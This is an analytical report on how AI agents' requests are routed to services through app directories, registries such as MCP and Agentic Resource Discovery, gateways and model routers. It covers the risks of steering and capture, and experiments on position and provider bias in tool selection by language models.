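# Intermediaries that route AI agents' requests: steering, capture and regulation

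## How an AI agent's request reaches a service

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes steps toward a goal on a user's behalf, such as searching, calling software or buying. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which only answer their users, and from ordinary software, which needs exact instructions. An agent can act on the world, for instance on a flight booking website, and can work from loose instructions. Agents became a mass consumer product in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since the middle of that year (Colville, 2026, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*).

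An AI agent rarely does a whole task alone. To book a hotel, it needs the hotel's website, a travel company's software or another agent. Anything it can call on like this is an agentic resource. The agent states the task in plain language, and this statement is called the intent. The routing layer is the chain of systems between the intent and the resource that carries it out. These systems list, filter, rank, choose and deliver resources. Different companies run different parts of the routing layer, and some have a commercial stake in what the agent chooses.

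Airline reservation systems, search engines, app stores and internet providers raised the same problem before agents did. Each came to stand between people and services, and regulators wrote, or tried to write, rules for each. For agents, the law might require those who run the steps between a request and a service to treat services alike (neutrality), let outsiders check what they did (audit), or let rivals in (access). What it should require depends on what those steps are and who controls them.

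### From the user's words to the booking

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a quiet hotel in Lyon under 150 euros and book it. The request can pass through six steps, though many requests skip one or two.

| Step | Who decides | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | The model's developer | How the model interprets the task, which brands it turns to first |
| The assistant's app directory | The company behind the assistant | Inclusion, placement, default partners, fees |
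| Registry or web search | The operator of the index | Inclusion, ranking |
| Choice from the shortlist | The model, using text that the services wrote | Rules on descriptions, ranking factors |
| Gateway or model router | The agent's developer, an employer or a cloud company | Permissions, defaults, sight of the traffic |
| Destination site | The hotel or booking platform | Terms of access, fees, blocking |

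A user who asks for a "quiet" hotel could mean one on a side street, one with thick windows or one with few noise complaints in its reviews, and the model picks a meaning before any hotel comes up. Some booking sites also appear far more often than others in a model's training text, and the model may go straight to one of those. James Liang, executive chairman of the booking site Trip.com, has raised the problem of how his company can win the trust of AI platforms and agents. Schaal (2026), in *OTAs Are Betting on Traveler Trust*, argues that travellers' trust in AI would hardly matter to online travel agencies if the models did not show the agencies' rooms.

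The next stage is the assistant's own list of connected services. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps with a handful of pilot partners, including Booking.com and Expedia, and later let other developers submit apps for review. These apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A user can type an app's name, or ChatGPT can suggest an app it identifies as relevant, PhocusWire reported.

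The terms of entry give the operator several kinds of control over apps. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, an app should do something ChatGPT does not already do natively, may not carry advertisements, and may not charge users extra for coming through ChatGPT. Apps with strong usefulness and user satisfaction may be placed better in the directory or suggested proactively. The requirement about native functions matters most for competition because OpenAI decides what to build in, so a trip planner accepted this year could in principle become a duplicate next year. Such a rule can amount to self-preferencing, in which an intermediary treats its own services better than rivals' in access, ranking or display.

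Admission to the directory does not guarantee that an assistant will use an app. The travel news site Skift connected Booking.com, Expedia and Viator to ChatGPT and then asked for travel help. *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (Skift, 2026) reports that ChatGPT at first replied that it could not use the apps, and each worked only after more prompting. Claude used its travel connections with little difficulty. The tests covered only three brands at one point in time, but developers of other apps describe similar problems. In the OpenAI forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, they ask which signals decide visibility, a question to which they could find no public answer, and one reports no traffic at all. People who post such complaints are not a random sample of developers.

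If no connected app fits, the agent can search a registry, which is an index of resources for agents, or use web search to find ordinary sites. The project behind MCP launched an official registry as a preview in September 2025. It holds the name, description and location of each MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. Its maintainers can remove spam, malicious code and impersonators (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but otherwise leave the listings alone. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the data as "deliberately unopinionated", and the Model Context Protocol charter for the working group in charge puts ranking and choosing between servers outside the group's remit.

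Someone still has to rank the servers, however. The project expects assistants to draw on marketplaces built on top of the registry, and lets those marketplaces add to and shape the list as they see fit. Agents are therefore not meant to consult the neutral part of the system directly. Small technical choices in the layer above can then greatly affect which services agents find. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents a search that matches a string of letters within the server's name. A search for "hotel" would miss a booking tool named "lyon-stays", however good the tool. In Agentic Resource Discovery, a newer search protocol for agents, registries return ranked candidates.

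The agent now has a shortlist of perhaps five tools, each with a name and a short description written by the service that offers it. The model chooses by reading this text. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* tells developers to treat it "like product copy". It advises them to collect test prompts, including some that name the product, some that only describe the outcome and some that should go elsewhere, then change one field at a time and record which tool ran. The plugin guidelines forbid descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over another, and names such as "pick_me" or "best". Developers can still make an accurate description more persuasive, and researchers have measured biases in how models choose among tools.

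An AI assistant's operator may directly set the factors the assistant uses to rank sellers. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT ranked products purely on relevance and that merchants' fees did not affect the results. But OpenAI listed five factors for choosing among merchants that sold the same product: availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout, OpenAI's own payment feature. Merchants pay OpenAI a fee to support that feature, so a merchant could improve its chances by adopting a product that earned OpenAI money, though it could not buy a better rank outright. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the other four factors but not Instant Checkout. OpenAI does not present either list as complete.

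An agent's call may pass through a gateway. Hayes and Downie (2026), in *Agent gateway*, distinguish three kinds. An API gateway is the entrance to a company's software services for any client. An AI gateway manages calls to AI models. An agent gateway covers everything the agent touches, including tools, data and other agents, and it can permit, block, route and log each call. An employer might run one so that employees' AI agents book only approved hotels. IBM, which published the article and sells agent software, says the gateway protects against dependence on any one tool supplier. That is plausible, but the gateway then becomes a chokepoint that one party controls and most requests must pass through.

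A model router sends each prompt to one of several AI models. By default, Microsoft's router picks the cheapest model whose quality is within a small range, for example 1 to 2 percent, of the best one for that prompt. A mode that favours savings widens the range to 5 or 6 percent. Microsoft adds new models to the current version without changing its version number, which customers can avoid by naming their own subset of models. InfoQ (2026) observed that most teams will never have touched that setting. OpenRouter, another routing service, chooses which company hosts a given model by comparing price, speed and reliability, which it measures from its own recent traffic. Callers can override the result by fixing an order or a maximum price. Neither service picks the hotel or other travel company, but Skift's comparison of ChatGPT and Claude suggests that a change of model can change which travel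 company gets the request.

Finally, the site the agent reaches may turn it away. United Airlines lets search engines index its public pages but requires written permission for AI agents (Southern, 2026, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). It bans unauthorised agents from booking, checking passengers in or changing accounts, according to a CBS News report quoted in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). A hotel chain could set the same terms. The review site Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to Neely (2026) in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. Neely thinks businesses block agents partly to keep intermediaries away from their customers, and perhaps partly to start negotiating a price.

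Security is another motive for refusing agents. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Обмеження та заборони*, reports that JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected to agents that use shared login details and read screens to move money. Other refusals are accidental, because sites mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). It can be hard to tell from outside whether a refusal is deliberate. Neely lists Delta among the companies that stop agents from booking, but Delta told reporters only that it had no booking connection for third-party agents and did not confirm any deliberate block.

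A commercial agreement lets an agent reach a service that might otherwise block it. In August 2026 Google began to let users in the United States book hotels inside AI Mode, its conversational search. As Byers (2026) explains in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, the user describes the trip, sees a list of hotels with reviews, chooses one and selects "Continue on Google", a button that appears beside ten integrated partners such as Booking.com, Expedia and Marriott. The user pays through Google Pay, and the hotel or platform remains the legal seller and handles customer service. Travolution's *Google officially integrates hotel booking into AI Mode* reports that partners outside the scheme still appear as links, so their guests must leave the conversation to book. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, points out that the new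 display of prices in loyalty points also lets Google see travel planning that used to happen on specialist sites.

### How small changes multiply

A service's share of requests is the probability that the index includes it, times the probability that it then makes the shortlist, times the probability that the model then picks it. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a small hotel in Lyon is suitable for 1,000 requests. For 80 percent of them, it appears in the index that the agent searches. When indexed, it is shortlisted half the time, and when shortlisted, it wins one request in five. It therefore receives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 of the requests, or 80.

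| Invented case | Indexed | Shortlisted | Picked | Requests won per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Fewer indexes list the hotel | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 70 |
| A ranking change drops it from some shortlists | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 64 |
| The model picks it less often | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Each chance falls by a tenth of its value | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 58 |

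In the middle three cases, one chance falls by ten percentage points. That is an eighth of 0.8, a fifth of 0.5 and half of 0.2, so the same drop matters most where the chance is already low. The bottom row may worry a regulator more. Three separate operators each make a small cut of a tenth to the hotel's chances, and together they reduce its requests by more than a quarter. The hotel sees only the fall in bookings and cannot tell which step caused it. Refusals add a further factor, because if the hotel's booking platform blocks the agent, the result is zero whatever the other numbers are.

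### Steering and capture

Any of these nudges might serve the user, as when a ranking change drops a noisy hotel from a search for quiet ones. Steering means moving an agent's or user's choice toward an option for reasons other than the user's interest, such as a commission. A registry can steer, and so can a hotel that writes a misleading description, even within a single request.

Capture is a slower process, in which a routing layer comes to serve its owner, those who pay it or a state, while users and services cannot easily leave. The difficulty of leaving matters as much as whom the layer serves. Competition may correct an assistant that steers its users badly if they can switch within a minute, but it may not if one company holds their calendar, payment details and years of preferences. An operator that has captured its users does not need to distort rankings, since it can raise the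 commission that hotels pay.

Colville worries about capture because of lock-in. He accepts that the risks are lower where people can easily change agents, but argues that personal agents are arriving in a market where switching is hard. By his count, Google's assistant sits among 29 of the company's own products, including Android, Gmail, Flights and Hotels. He also warns that states with influence over such firms could gain from the concentration. His evidence concerns the advantages these firms start with, and six large companies now offer rival agents, so capture remains a forecast. There is a precedent in gatekeepers, the large platforms that businesses must go through to reach users. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets regulators formally designate platforms as gatekeepers and imposes fixed duties on those designated, including limits on favouring their own services.

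### What changes when an agent does the searching

Someone who looks for a hotel in Lyon on a search page sees a list. The page's owner may rank the results in its own favour, but the user can scroll past the top result, notice an advertising label and compare hotels. An AI agent may return only one hotel, already booked. The user then doesn't see the options the agent rejected, which may include a cheaper room nearby, or how it interpreted a request for somewhere "quiet".

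Some products still leave a decision to the user. Travel Weekly's *Hotel and flight bookings are coming to Google's AI Mode* reported that Google planned to let users choose the booking partner. The hotel groups Radisson and Motel 6 launched ChatGPT apps in July 2026 that stop before payment. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) discusses those launches and cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9 percent of people wanted AI to buy for them. Users of these products can still object before the purchase. Meta's Muse, by contrast, can browse, fill a basket and place the order.

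When the agent acts on its own choice, a mistake costs money before anyone reviews it, and the user may have to pay. Barnum warned that JPMorgan customers who give an agent their login details may be liable for what it does. Users cannot easily check afterwards whether the call went where it should have. The French competition authority has tested this problem itself. A hotel that never made the shortlist has even less information, because it has no record of the request.

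## Agentic Resource Discovery: a search protocol for agents

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a draft open specification for how AI agents search for tools, services and other agents. Microsoft, Google, GitHub, Hugging Face, GoDaddy and several other companies announced it in June 2026. It covers the registry step of the hotel example, where an agent without a suitable tool searches an index for one. Any company can build a registry to the specification. Hugging Face stresses in *Agentic Resource Discovery* (2026) that ARD is neither a product nor a marketplace.

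The companies want to replace the current manual process, in which a user, developer or IT administrator finds each tool, decides whether to trust it and connects it to the agent. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, a new installation of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot comes with a small set of tools, and a keen developer might work with dozens. Hundreds of thousands exist, but the agent can use only those that someone has connected.

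### From a catalog file to a call

Suppose a travel company wants agents to find its booking service for Lyon hotels. It lists its agentic resources in a file called ai-catalog.json at a standard address on its own website. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated 28 May, requires each entry to have an identifier, a name, a type (an MCP server, for example) and either the full technical description or a link to it. The company can add a summary, keywords and sample requests, such as "find a quiet hotel in Lyon". The draft recommends two to five samples, which registries use for ranking.

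Registries then crawl the web for these files and copy them into an index, as search engines do with pages. The travel company does not have to register with anyone. It can help crawlers find its file by pointing to it in its site's code or in its domain name records.

When a user asks for a hotel, the agent sends the request in plain language to the registry's search function, which the specification calls POST /search. POST is a standard web method for sending data to a server. The agent can add filters, for instance to accept only MCP servers or only services with a particular security report. Each registry interprets the request in its own way, and Bu and colleagues sketch two methods. An AI model can break the request into requirements, such as hotel booking and a price limit. The registry can also convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so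 that a search for "foreign exchange" also finds services that use the word "forex".

In a worked example from AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project on agent discovery, an agent sends a registry a request containing the words "book me a flight to Tokyo" and a limit of three results. The registry returns one result, called Travel Concierge. The entry gives the service's type, its address, the registry it came from, a score of 95 and an identifier that includes the publisher's domain, acme.com. A separate list of referrals names another registry that the agent could try. The reply has no standard field for explaining the score, listing the services that the registry passed over or disclosing that someone paid.

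Finally, the agent calls Travel Concierge directly, through whichever protocol that service uses. ARD plays no part in the booking or the payment. The registry therefore receives the search query but no record of the sale, so its owner would normally learn whether the suggestion was good only by also running the agent.

### What moves out of the model

In most agents today, software puts the descriptions of all the tools a developer has connected into the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, and the model picks a tool. With thousands of tools, the descriptions no longer fit. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026, version of 26 August) gives this as the reason for moving the search to a separate service. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, that service returns only the two or three most relevant descriptions.

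The model still makes the final choice, so its own biases still matter. But if 1,000 resources could do a task and the registry returns three, the registry has rejected 997 before the model reads anything. The rejected resources are also harder to see, because only the registry's operator knows the full set that a search considered, whereas a developer who connects tools by hand knows every candidate.

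The shift also has clear benefits. A registry gives a small booking service that no developer had heard of some chance of being used, where before it had none. Registries can also use information that thin tool descriptions lack, such as the publisher identity, compliance records and usage patterns mentioned in the August version. Usage patterns could favour services that are already popular. They could also favour registries whose owners run a large assistant, because those owners can see which tools people use.

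Publishers also gain a new way to influence the result. A hotel beside a railway line can put "find a quiet hotel in Lyon" among its sample requests, and the May draft does not require registries to check whether the claim is true. Registries will have to guard against such exaggeration, and disclosing their ranking methods in full would help publishers who exaggerate. A registry operator can therefore have an honest reason for keeping those methods secret as well as a selfish one.

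### What the specification fixes and what it leaves open

Registries can draw on one another, which is called federation. The May draft lets an agent choose among three modes. In automatic mode, the default, the registry queries other registries itself and merges their results with its own. In referral mode, it returns its own results and names other registries for the agent to try. The third mode turns federation off. Bu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to book a flight to Tokyo and file the expense report. Its employer's registry returns an internal expense tool and a referral to a public registry, where the agent finds a flight service.

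The August version keeps this search function and the section on federation. It mainly changes the vocabulary publishers use to describe their resources, and existing catalog files remain valid.

| Matter | Rule under ARD | Left to each registry |
|---|---|---|
| Format of entries and searches | Detailed | Which extra fields agents can filter on |
| Publisher identity | Registries must check that a publisher controls the domain it names | Whom to exclude, which further proofs to ask for |
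| Federation | Three modes | Which other registries to query, how to merge results |
| Ranking | Order by relevance, with a score from 0 to 100 | What relevance means and how to calculate it |
| Paid placement | None | Everything |
| Self-preferencing | None | Everything |
| Reasons for results | None | Everything |
| Logs | Only a non-binding section on observability | What to record and who may see it |

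The identity rule is the strongest protection in the specification. Every identifier contains a domain name, so a fraudster cannot publish a "tax agent" under Google's domain without controlling it. This proves who published a resource but not whether it is any good, a judgement the FAQ leaves to the registry and the agent. The May draft also forbids agents from treating the relevance score as a safety or compliance rating. The rule works less well for people who have no website of their own. In an example in the draft, an independent developer called Alice publishes a weather tool with an identifier that contains Hugging Face's domain, so her identity in every registry depends on Hugging Face.

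The rule on ranking is much weaker. Registries must order results by relevance, so an operator that openly sold the top place would arguably break the rule. But the operator defines relevance and calculates the score, so it could treat a commercial agreement with itself as a sign of reliability. ChatGPT has already used a merchant's use of OpenAI's own payment feature as a ranking factor. The project's official testing tool would be unlikely to catch this kind of favoritism. It sends a registry a search and checks the form of the reply, including error codes, page breaks and scores, so a registry that put its owner's hotels first in every search could pass.

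Registries also decide which resources are eligible. Hugging Face's registry converts the results of the company's existing search into ARD's format. It includes only applications that are currently running, and by default it returns "skills", sets of written instructions for agents. An agent has to ask specifically for MCP servers. These are sensible engineering choices, but they remove some candidates before ranking begins.

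Two functions in the specification could help an outside auditor see what a registry contains. One counts the entries that match a search, grouped by publisher, for example. The other lists entries without ranking them by relevance. With the first, an auditor could learn that a registry's owner published 5 percent of the matching hotel services, then compare that with the owner's share of top results. Both functions are optional, however, so the owner can avoid the comparison by leaving them out.

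Microsoft defends the variation between registries on the grounds that some will aim for broad coverage and others for quality or a single field, so an agent should expect different answers from each. In the same post, it writes that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set", and presents this as an advantage for businesses that want to restrict their agents to approved tools. The defence is convincing on ranking methods, because a uniform formula would rule out specialist registries, such as one that ranked hotels by wheelchair access. But it does not justify the absence of a disclosure rule, since registries could use any ranking method and still be required to label paid results. Publishers can now add vocabularies to their entries without a change to the specification, so a common label for paid results might be fairly easy to add, though someone would still have to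 make registries use it.

### Who can change it

According to API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery*, a profile from a research site on software interfaces, three people could approve changes in the summer of 2026: Junjie Bu of Google, Shaun Smith of Hugging Face and R.V. Guha, whom the specification lists with Microsoft in May and without an employer in August. Anyone proposing a substantive change had to open a public discussion first, and the project kept a public record of nine design decisions. It had no charter, membership list or working groups. The project's website had added a governance page by late August, so the arrangements may have become more formal since.

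The informality has already caused some trouble. The prefix on identifiers changed from "urn:ai" to "urn:air" after the May draft. At the end of July, the catalogs published by DataRobot and Opus still used the old prefix and failed the official test. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) blames the documentation, not the companies, because the project had not published numbered releases.

The authors' control is limited because ARD's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and modify it, so unhappy companies could start their own version. They would need registries and agents to adopt it, though, and several of ARD's backers run the popular ones. Google acknowledges that ARD also builds on a catalog format from a working group under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit body that hosts open-source projects. The search rules are not hosted by a similar body, so a requirement to disclose paid results would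 need the approval of authors whose employers run registries or intend to.

Rival standards could weaken this control too. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) lists at least two other projects that deal with how agents find one another, and observes that whoever controls how agents find services influences which ones they find easily, or at all. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to Branscombe as a "land grab".

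### Two designs that leave ranking out

The official MCP registry is a single list, and the marketplaces built on it do the ranking. The registry's maintainers could gain control by removing servers, since a removed server may also disappear from every marketplace that relies on the list. In practice, though, the marketplaces probably have more power.

MCP is ahead of ARD on governance. Anthropic gave the protocol to a new body under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, and Agentic AI Foundation (2025) names Block and OpenAI as the other founding contributors. InfoQ (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Bloomberg, Cloudflare and Google joined as Platinum members. Because several rivals share the foundation, none can easily change the protocol to suit itself. But some of these companies also sell assistants or run marketplaces, so they have little reason to use the foundation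 to restrict how marketplaces rank.

The NANDA index, led by Ramesh Raskar at the MIT Media Lab, does even less. For each agent, it stores a short signed record that links the agent's name to a separate document listing what the agent can do, where to reach it and which outside bodies vouch for it. The index resolves the name, and the searching agent reads the document and makes its own choice. The Agent Name Service, another 2025 proposal, also works with names and ties each one to a digital certificate, as secure websites do.

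Name indexes like these are easier to police than ranked ones. If an index returns the wrong address for a name, the agent's owner can prove the error, whereas a hotel that comes fourth in a ranking cannot prove the ranking is wrong, because there is no correct ranking to compare it with. The operators of a name index can still refuse or delete a name, and in the Agent Name Service the certificate issuer could withdraw a certificate.

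A larger limitation of a name index is that somebody has to know the name. The user in the hotel example asked for a quiet room in Lyon without naming a booking service, so a search engine, an ARD-style registry or the model's own memory has to turn that request into candidates. Control would then move to whichever system does this, and the thin index would stay neutral but have little influence. The web's domain name system already works this way, with search engines handling the job of finding sites.

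### Will federation prevent a chokepoint?

Supporters of ARD have a good case. A publisher describes its service once, on its own domain, and any registry can index it without permission. If one registry leaves the service out, another can include it, and an agent can query both. New registries do not have to persuade publishers to submit anything, so starting one should be cheap. Microsoft compares ARD with the domain name system, in which a company can handle its private names itself and still reach the public ones. ARD also provides a standard way to combine results from different registries, which web search engines lack.

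The benefit depends on how many agents use more than one registry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two registries each list 80 percent of suitable hotels, independently of each other. An agent that searches one registry misses 20 percent of the hotels, while an agent that searches both misses 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If only one agent in ten searches both, agents miss an average of 18.4 percent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4), which is barely an improvement. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because both registries crawl the same files and are likely to overlook the same small hotels.

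Most agents will probably search whatever registry their vendor has chosen. Bu and colleagues write that the three modes give the client "full control over the federation topology", but the client is the agent's software, which the vendor writes. An introduction on the project's website, also titled *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, lets the system's designer decide what to search, when to search and what to do with the results. A user would benefit from federation only if the vendor allowed it or offered a setting.

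GitHub's agent finder, which brings ARD to Copilot, searches either GitHub's curated catalog or a company's private registry. A large company can therefore replace the default catalog, but this would take an individual developer some effort. Hugging Face's search tool accepts the address of another registry, but someone has to know the address and type it in.

The registries have also done little so far to refer agents to other operators' registries. When API Evangelist queried ARD's four reference registries in July 2026, every referral led to another index run by the same operator. The public registry in the specification's own examples did not exist at the address given. These are early tests of a draft, and federation may work differently in a few years. But companies have a reason to keep searches in their own registries, because the searches reveal what users want.

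*Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, a blog post on dri.es, describes another default. An agent asked about the future of Drupal, a web publishing system, will probably search Google and may never look at specialist sites. Because agents already have a general search engine, ARD registries will have to be noticeably better at finding tools before vendors add those registries.

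The argument from defaults is stronger on current evidence. It would weaken if a major assistant began to query outside registries automatically, or let users add a registry as easily as they can change a browser's search engine.

### Adoption so far

Few organisations had published catalogs by the summer. API Evangelist checked 43,834 domains for the ARD file and could reach 37,751 of them. As of 31 July 2026 it counted nine publishers, including Zapier, Airtable, ClickHouse and Hugging Face, or about one in 4,200 reachable domains. Four of the nine passed the official test. By comparison, API Evangelist found 672 reachable MCP servers in its wider research.

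The companies backing the protocol were not much quicker to adopt it than others. API Evangelist searched 127 domains belonging to the eleven contributing companies and found catalogs from only two, Hugging Face and Cisco. It also found that no agent queried the reference registries unless a developer connected them by hand. GitHub's agent finder may be a partial exception, since InfoQ (2026) describes it as an early implementation that finds tools while Copilot is working.

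These figures need some caution. The check took place only nine weeks after the draft appeared, when most companies had barely had time to react. The domains come from API Evangelist's catalog of companies that offer software interfaces. Such companies ought to be unusually likely to publish the file, so the rate across the whole web is presumably lower. API Evangelist's *The ARD Standard* (2026) was also produced with AI, and the site's counts do not always agree. It counts seven of the nine publishers as outside the group of backers, but its list includes eight outsiders.

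OpenAI and Anthropic, which run two of the best-known assistants, are not listed as contributors, although the project's website has guides for connecting ChatGPT and Claude. Amazon's cloud business is not listed either, but it gave feedback on the draft, according to HKU SPACE's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*.

Google has done the most to promote the specification since then. At launch it promised to support ARD within months in Agent Registry, its product for business customers. In September it added a check for ARD to Lighthouse, its free tool for testing websites (Southern, 2026, *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*). The check is also due to appear in Chrome's developer tools and in PageSpeed Insights, another Google testing service. Many web developers use these tools, so the number of catalogs may well have grown since July. More catalogs would give every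 registry more to index, but would not give an assistant's vendor any new reason to search a registry other than its own.

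## Experiments on which tool a model picks

Researchers can study in isolation how a model chooses from a shortlist of tools. They give the model several tools that do the same job, send it many requests, and change one detail at a time, such as the order of the list or the wording of a description. If the model's choices change when nothing that matters to the user has changed, the model is biased.

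### Five services that do the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested which tools seven models picked. They took real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software interfaces, and sorted them into ten groups of five. The services in each group did the same task, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could answer, and the researchers removed by hand any that suited one provider better than the others.

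Each model received every request five times. The list of services rotated by one place each time, so every service came first exactly once. This separates a preference for a provider from a preference for a position in the list.

Blankenstein and colleagues measure both with the total variation distance, which is how far the actual shares are from an equal split. For K services, where p is each service's share, it is ½ × Σ |p − 1/K|. Suppose five services receive 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the requests. An equal split would give each 20 percent, so the first service is 40 points above its equal share and the other four are each 10 points below. These gaps add up to 80 points, and half of that gives a score of 0.4. The sum is halved because each misplaced request is counted twice, once as an excess at the service that received it and once as a shortfall at another service. A score of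 0.4 means that 40 in every 100 requests would have to move to make the shares equal. If one service received every request, the score would be 0.8, the maximum for five services.

The same formula gives a position score, with places in the list instead of providers. The combined score is the average of the two.

| Model | Provider bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
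| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Most of the seven models have high combined scores, not far from the 0.4 that a completely fixed habit would produce. A model that always took the first entry would score 0.8 for position and 0 for provider, which gives a combined score of 0.4. Its provider score would be 0 because the rotation puts each service at the top once. A model that always chose the same provider would also have a combined score of 0.4.

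Models' habits varied by task. List order had little effect when a model strongly preferred one service, but models relied on it when no service stood out. Among tools that convert addresses into coordinates, every model sent most requests to a single service. Five of the seven models also tended to favour the same services, so a provider that one model rarely picks cannot count on other models to make up the lost requests.

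### What the models respond to

The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. The number of parameters and the amount of promotional language had little consistent influence. A statistical model using all seven of the researchers' measures explained only 14 to 39 percent of the variation, so a provider could not learn most of the reason for its share by studying its own listing.

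Blankenstein and colleagues then found that replacing descriptions with random characters changed the models' choices much more than replacing names did. When they swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in a group, the two sometimes traded places, but in other groups the swap changed very little. Removing the meaning from all of the text made the choices less even, presumably because the models still had some preference and no longer had any information to correct it.

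Some of that preference probably comes from training. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 3.5 million additional tokens (word fragments) of invented blog notes, how-to guides and similar documents that kept mentioning one language-identification service. The service's share of requests rose from 0.6 percent to 12.2 percent after a third of the extra training, and ended at 12.8 percent. That was still below the 20 percent of an equal split, so exposure explains only part of the pattern. Ordinary training data does not mention one product so heavily, but widely discussed services do appear in it more often and could gain an advantage without anyone planning it.

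### Tests on 2026 models

The seven models in *BiasBusters* are now old. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five newer ones in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They built sets of two, three or five tools that differed in exactly one field, such as the name or the description.

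When tools are nearly identical, their position in the list still decides which one a model picks. When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, all five models picked the one listed first in 92 to 100 percent of trials. A registry that ranks two near-identical services therefore largely determines which one a model picks.

A user's explicit need can override the effect of the order in which tools are listed. The researchers gave one of two email tools an extra field for copying in another person. When the user asked to copy someone in, every model picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

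Changes to a tool's parameters, the fields a model fills in when it uses the tool, had the strongest effects. Developers write these fields to specify how a tool works, and a person browsing a directory would hardly notice them. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the share of times models picked it over an otherwise identical tool to between 1 and 10 percent. Renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35 to 51 percent. This is probably because "recipient_id" looks like an internal account number, while the request contained an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same written explanation of the field. The models also tended to prefer tools that list each field separately over tools that bundle them together.

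This sensitivity can work against the user. When only the tool with the unattractive field name could copy someone in, as the user had asked, three of the five models chose it in just 53 to 67 percent of trials.

*BiasBusters* found that parameters mattered less than any other text. The difference from Li, Qiao and Gao's result does not prove that models have changed, because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the explanations of the fields while Li, Qiao and Gao changed the fields themselves. Users do now seem able to avoid some position bias by paying for more reasoning. Li, Qiao and Gao turned extended reasoning off or down to the minimum. Wadi and Ma (2026) varied it across 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, and found that position mattered at the moment of choice mainly when reasoning effort was low. Reasoning costs money and takes time, so the operator of a free assistant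 has a reason to keep it low.

### Should every service get an equal share?

An equal split is a fair target only if the services are equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues checked that all five services in a group could do the task, but that check did not cover price, speed or accuracy. If, to use invented numbers, one weather service were right 99 percent of the time and its four rivals 90 percent, an equal split would give users a correct forecast 91.8 percent of the time. A model that always picked the most accurate service would give them one 99 percent of the time, but would get the worst possible provider score.

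The position score does not have this problem because the researchers rotated the list, so a service's place in it had nothing to do with its quality. The position results are therefore stronger evidence of bias. A model that uses the order only to break a real tie does not harm its user, but the providers further down the list still lose business.

The provider scores are harder to interpret. The models had only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and what they had learned in training, so their preferences could not be based on measured quality. They might still have preferred better services, since some services are widely discussed because they are good, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

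The same doubt applies to the team's remedy, in which a small model filters the list for services that can do the task and a random draw then picks one of them. In the test, this cut the combined score from 0.38 to 0.09. The filter almost never let in an unsuitable service, but it left out about 11 percent of the suitable ones, and a service that it regularly leaves out gets no requests from that agent.

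A random draw would also favor a company that listed the same service under three names, since each listing could be drawn. It would ignore any available information about quality, too. An operator that measures price, speed and failures, as OpenRouter does, could weight the draw by them, but then someone has to check the weights.

### Shops with better and worse products

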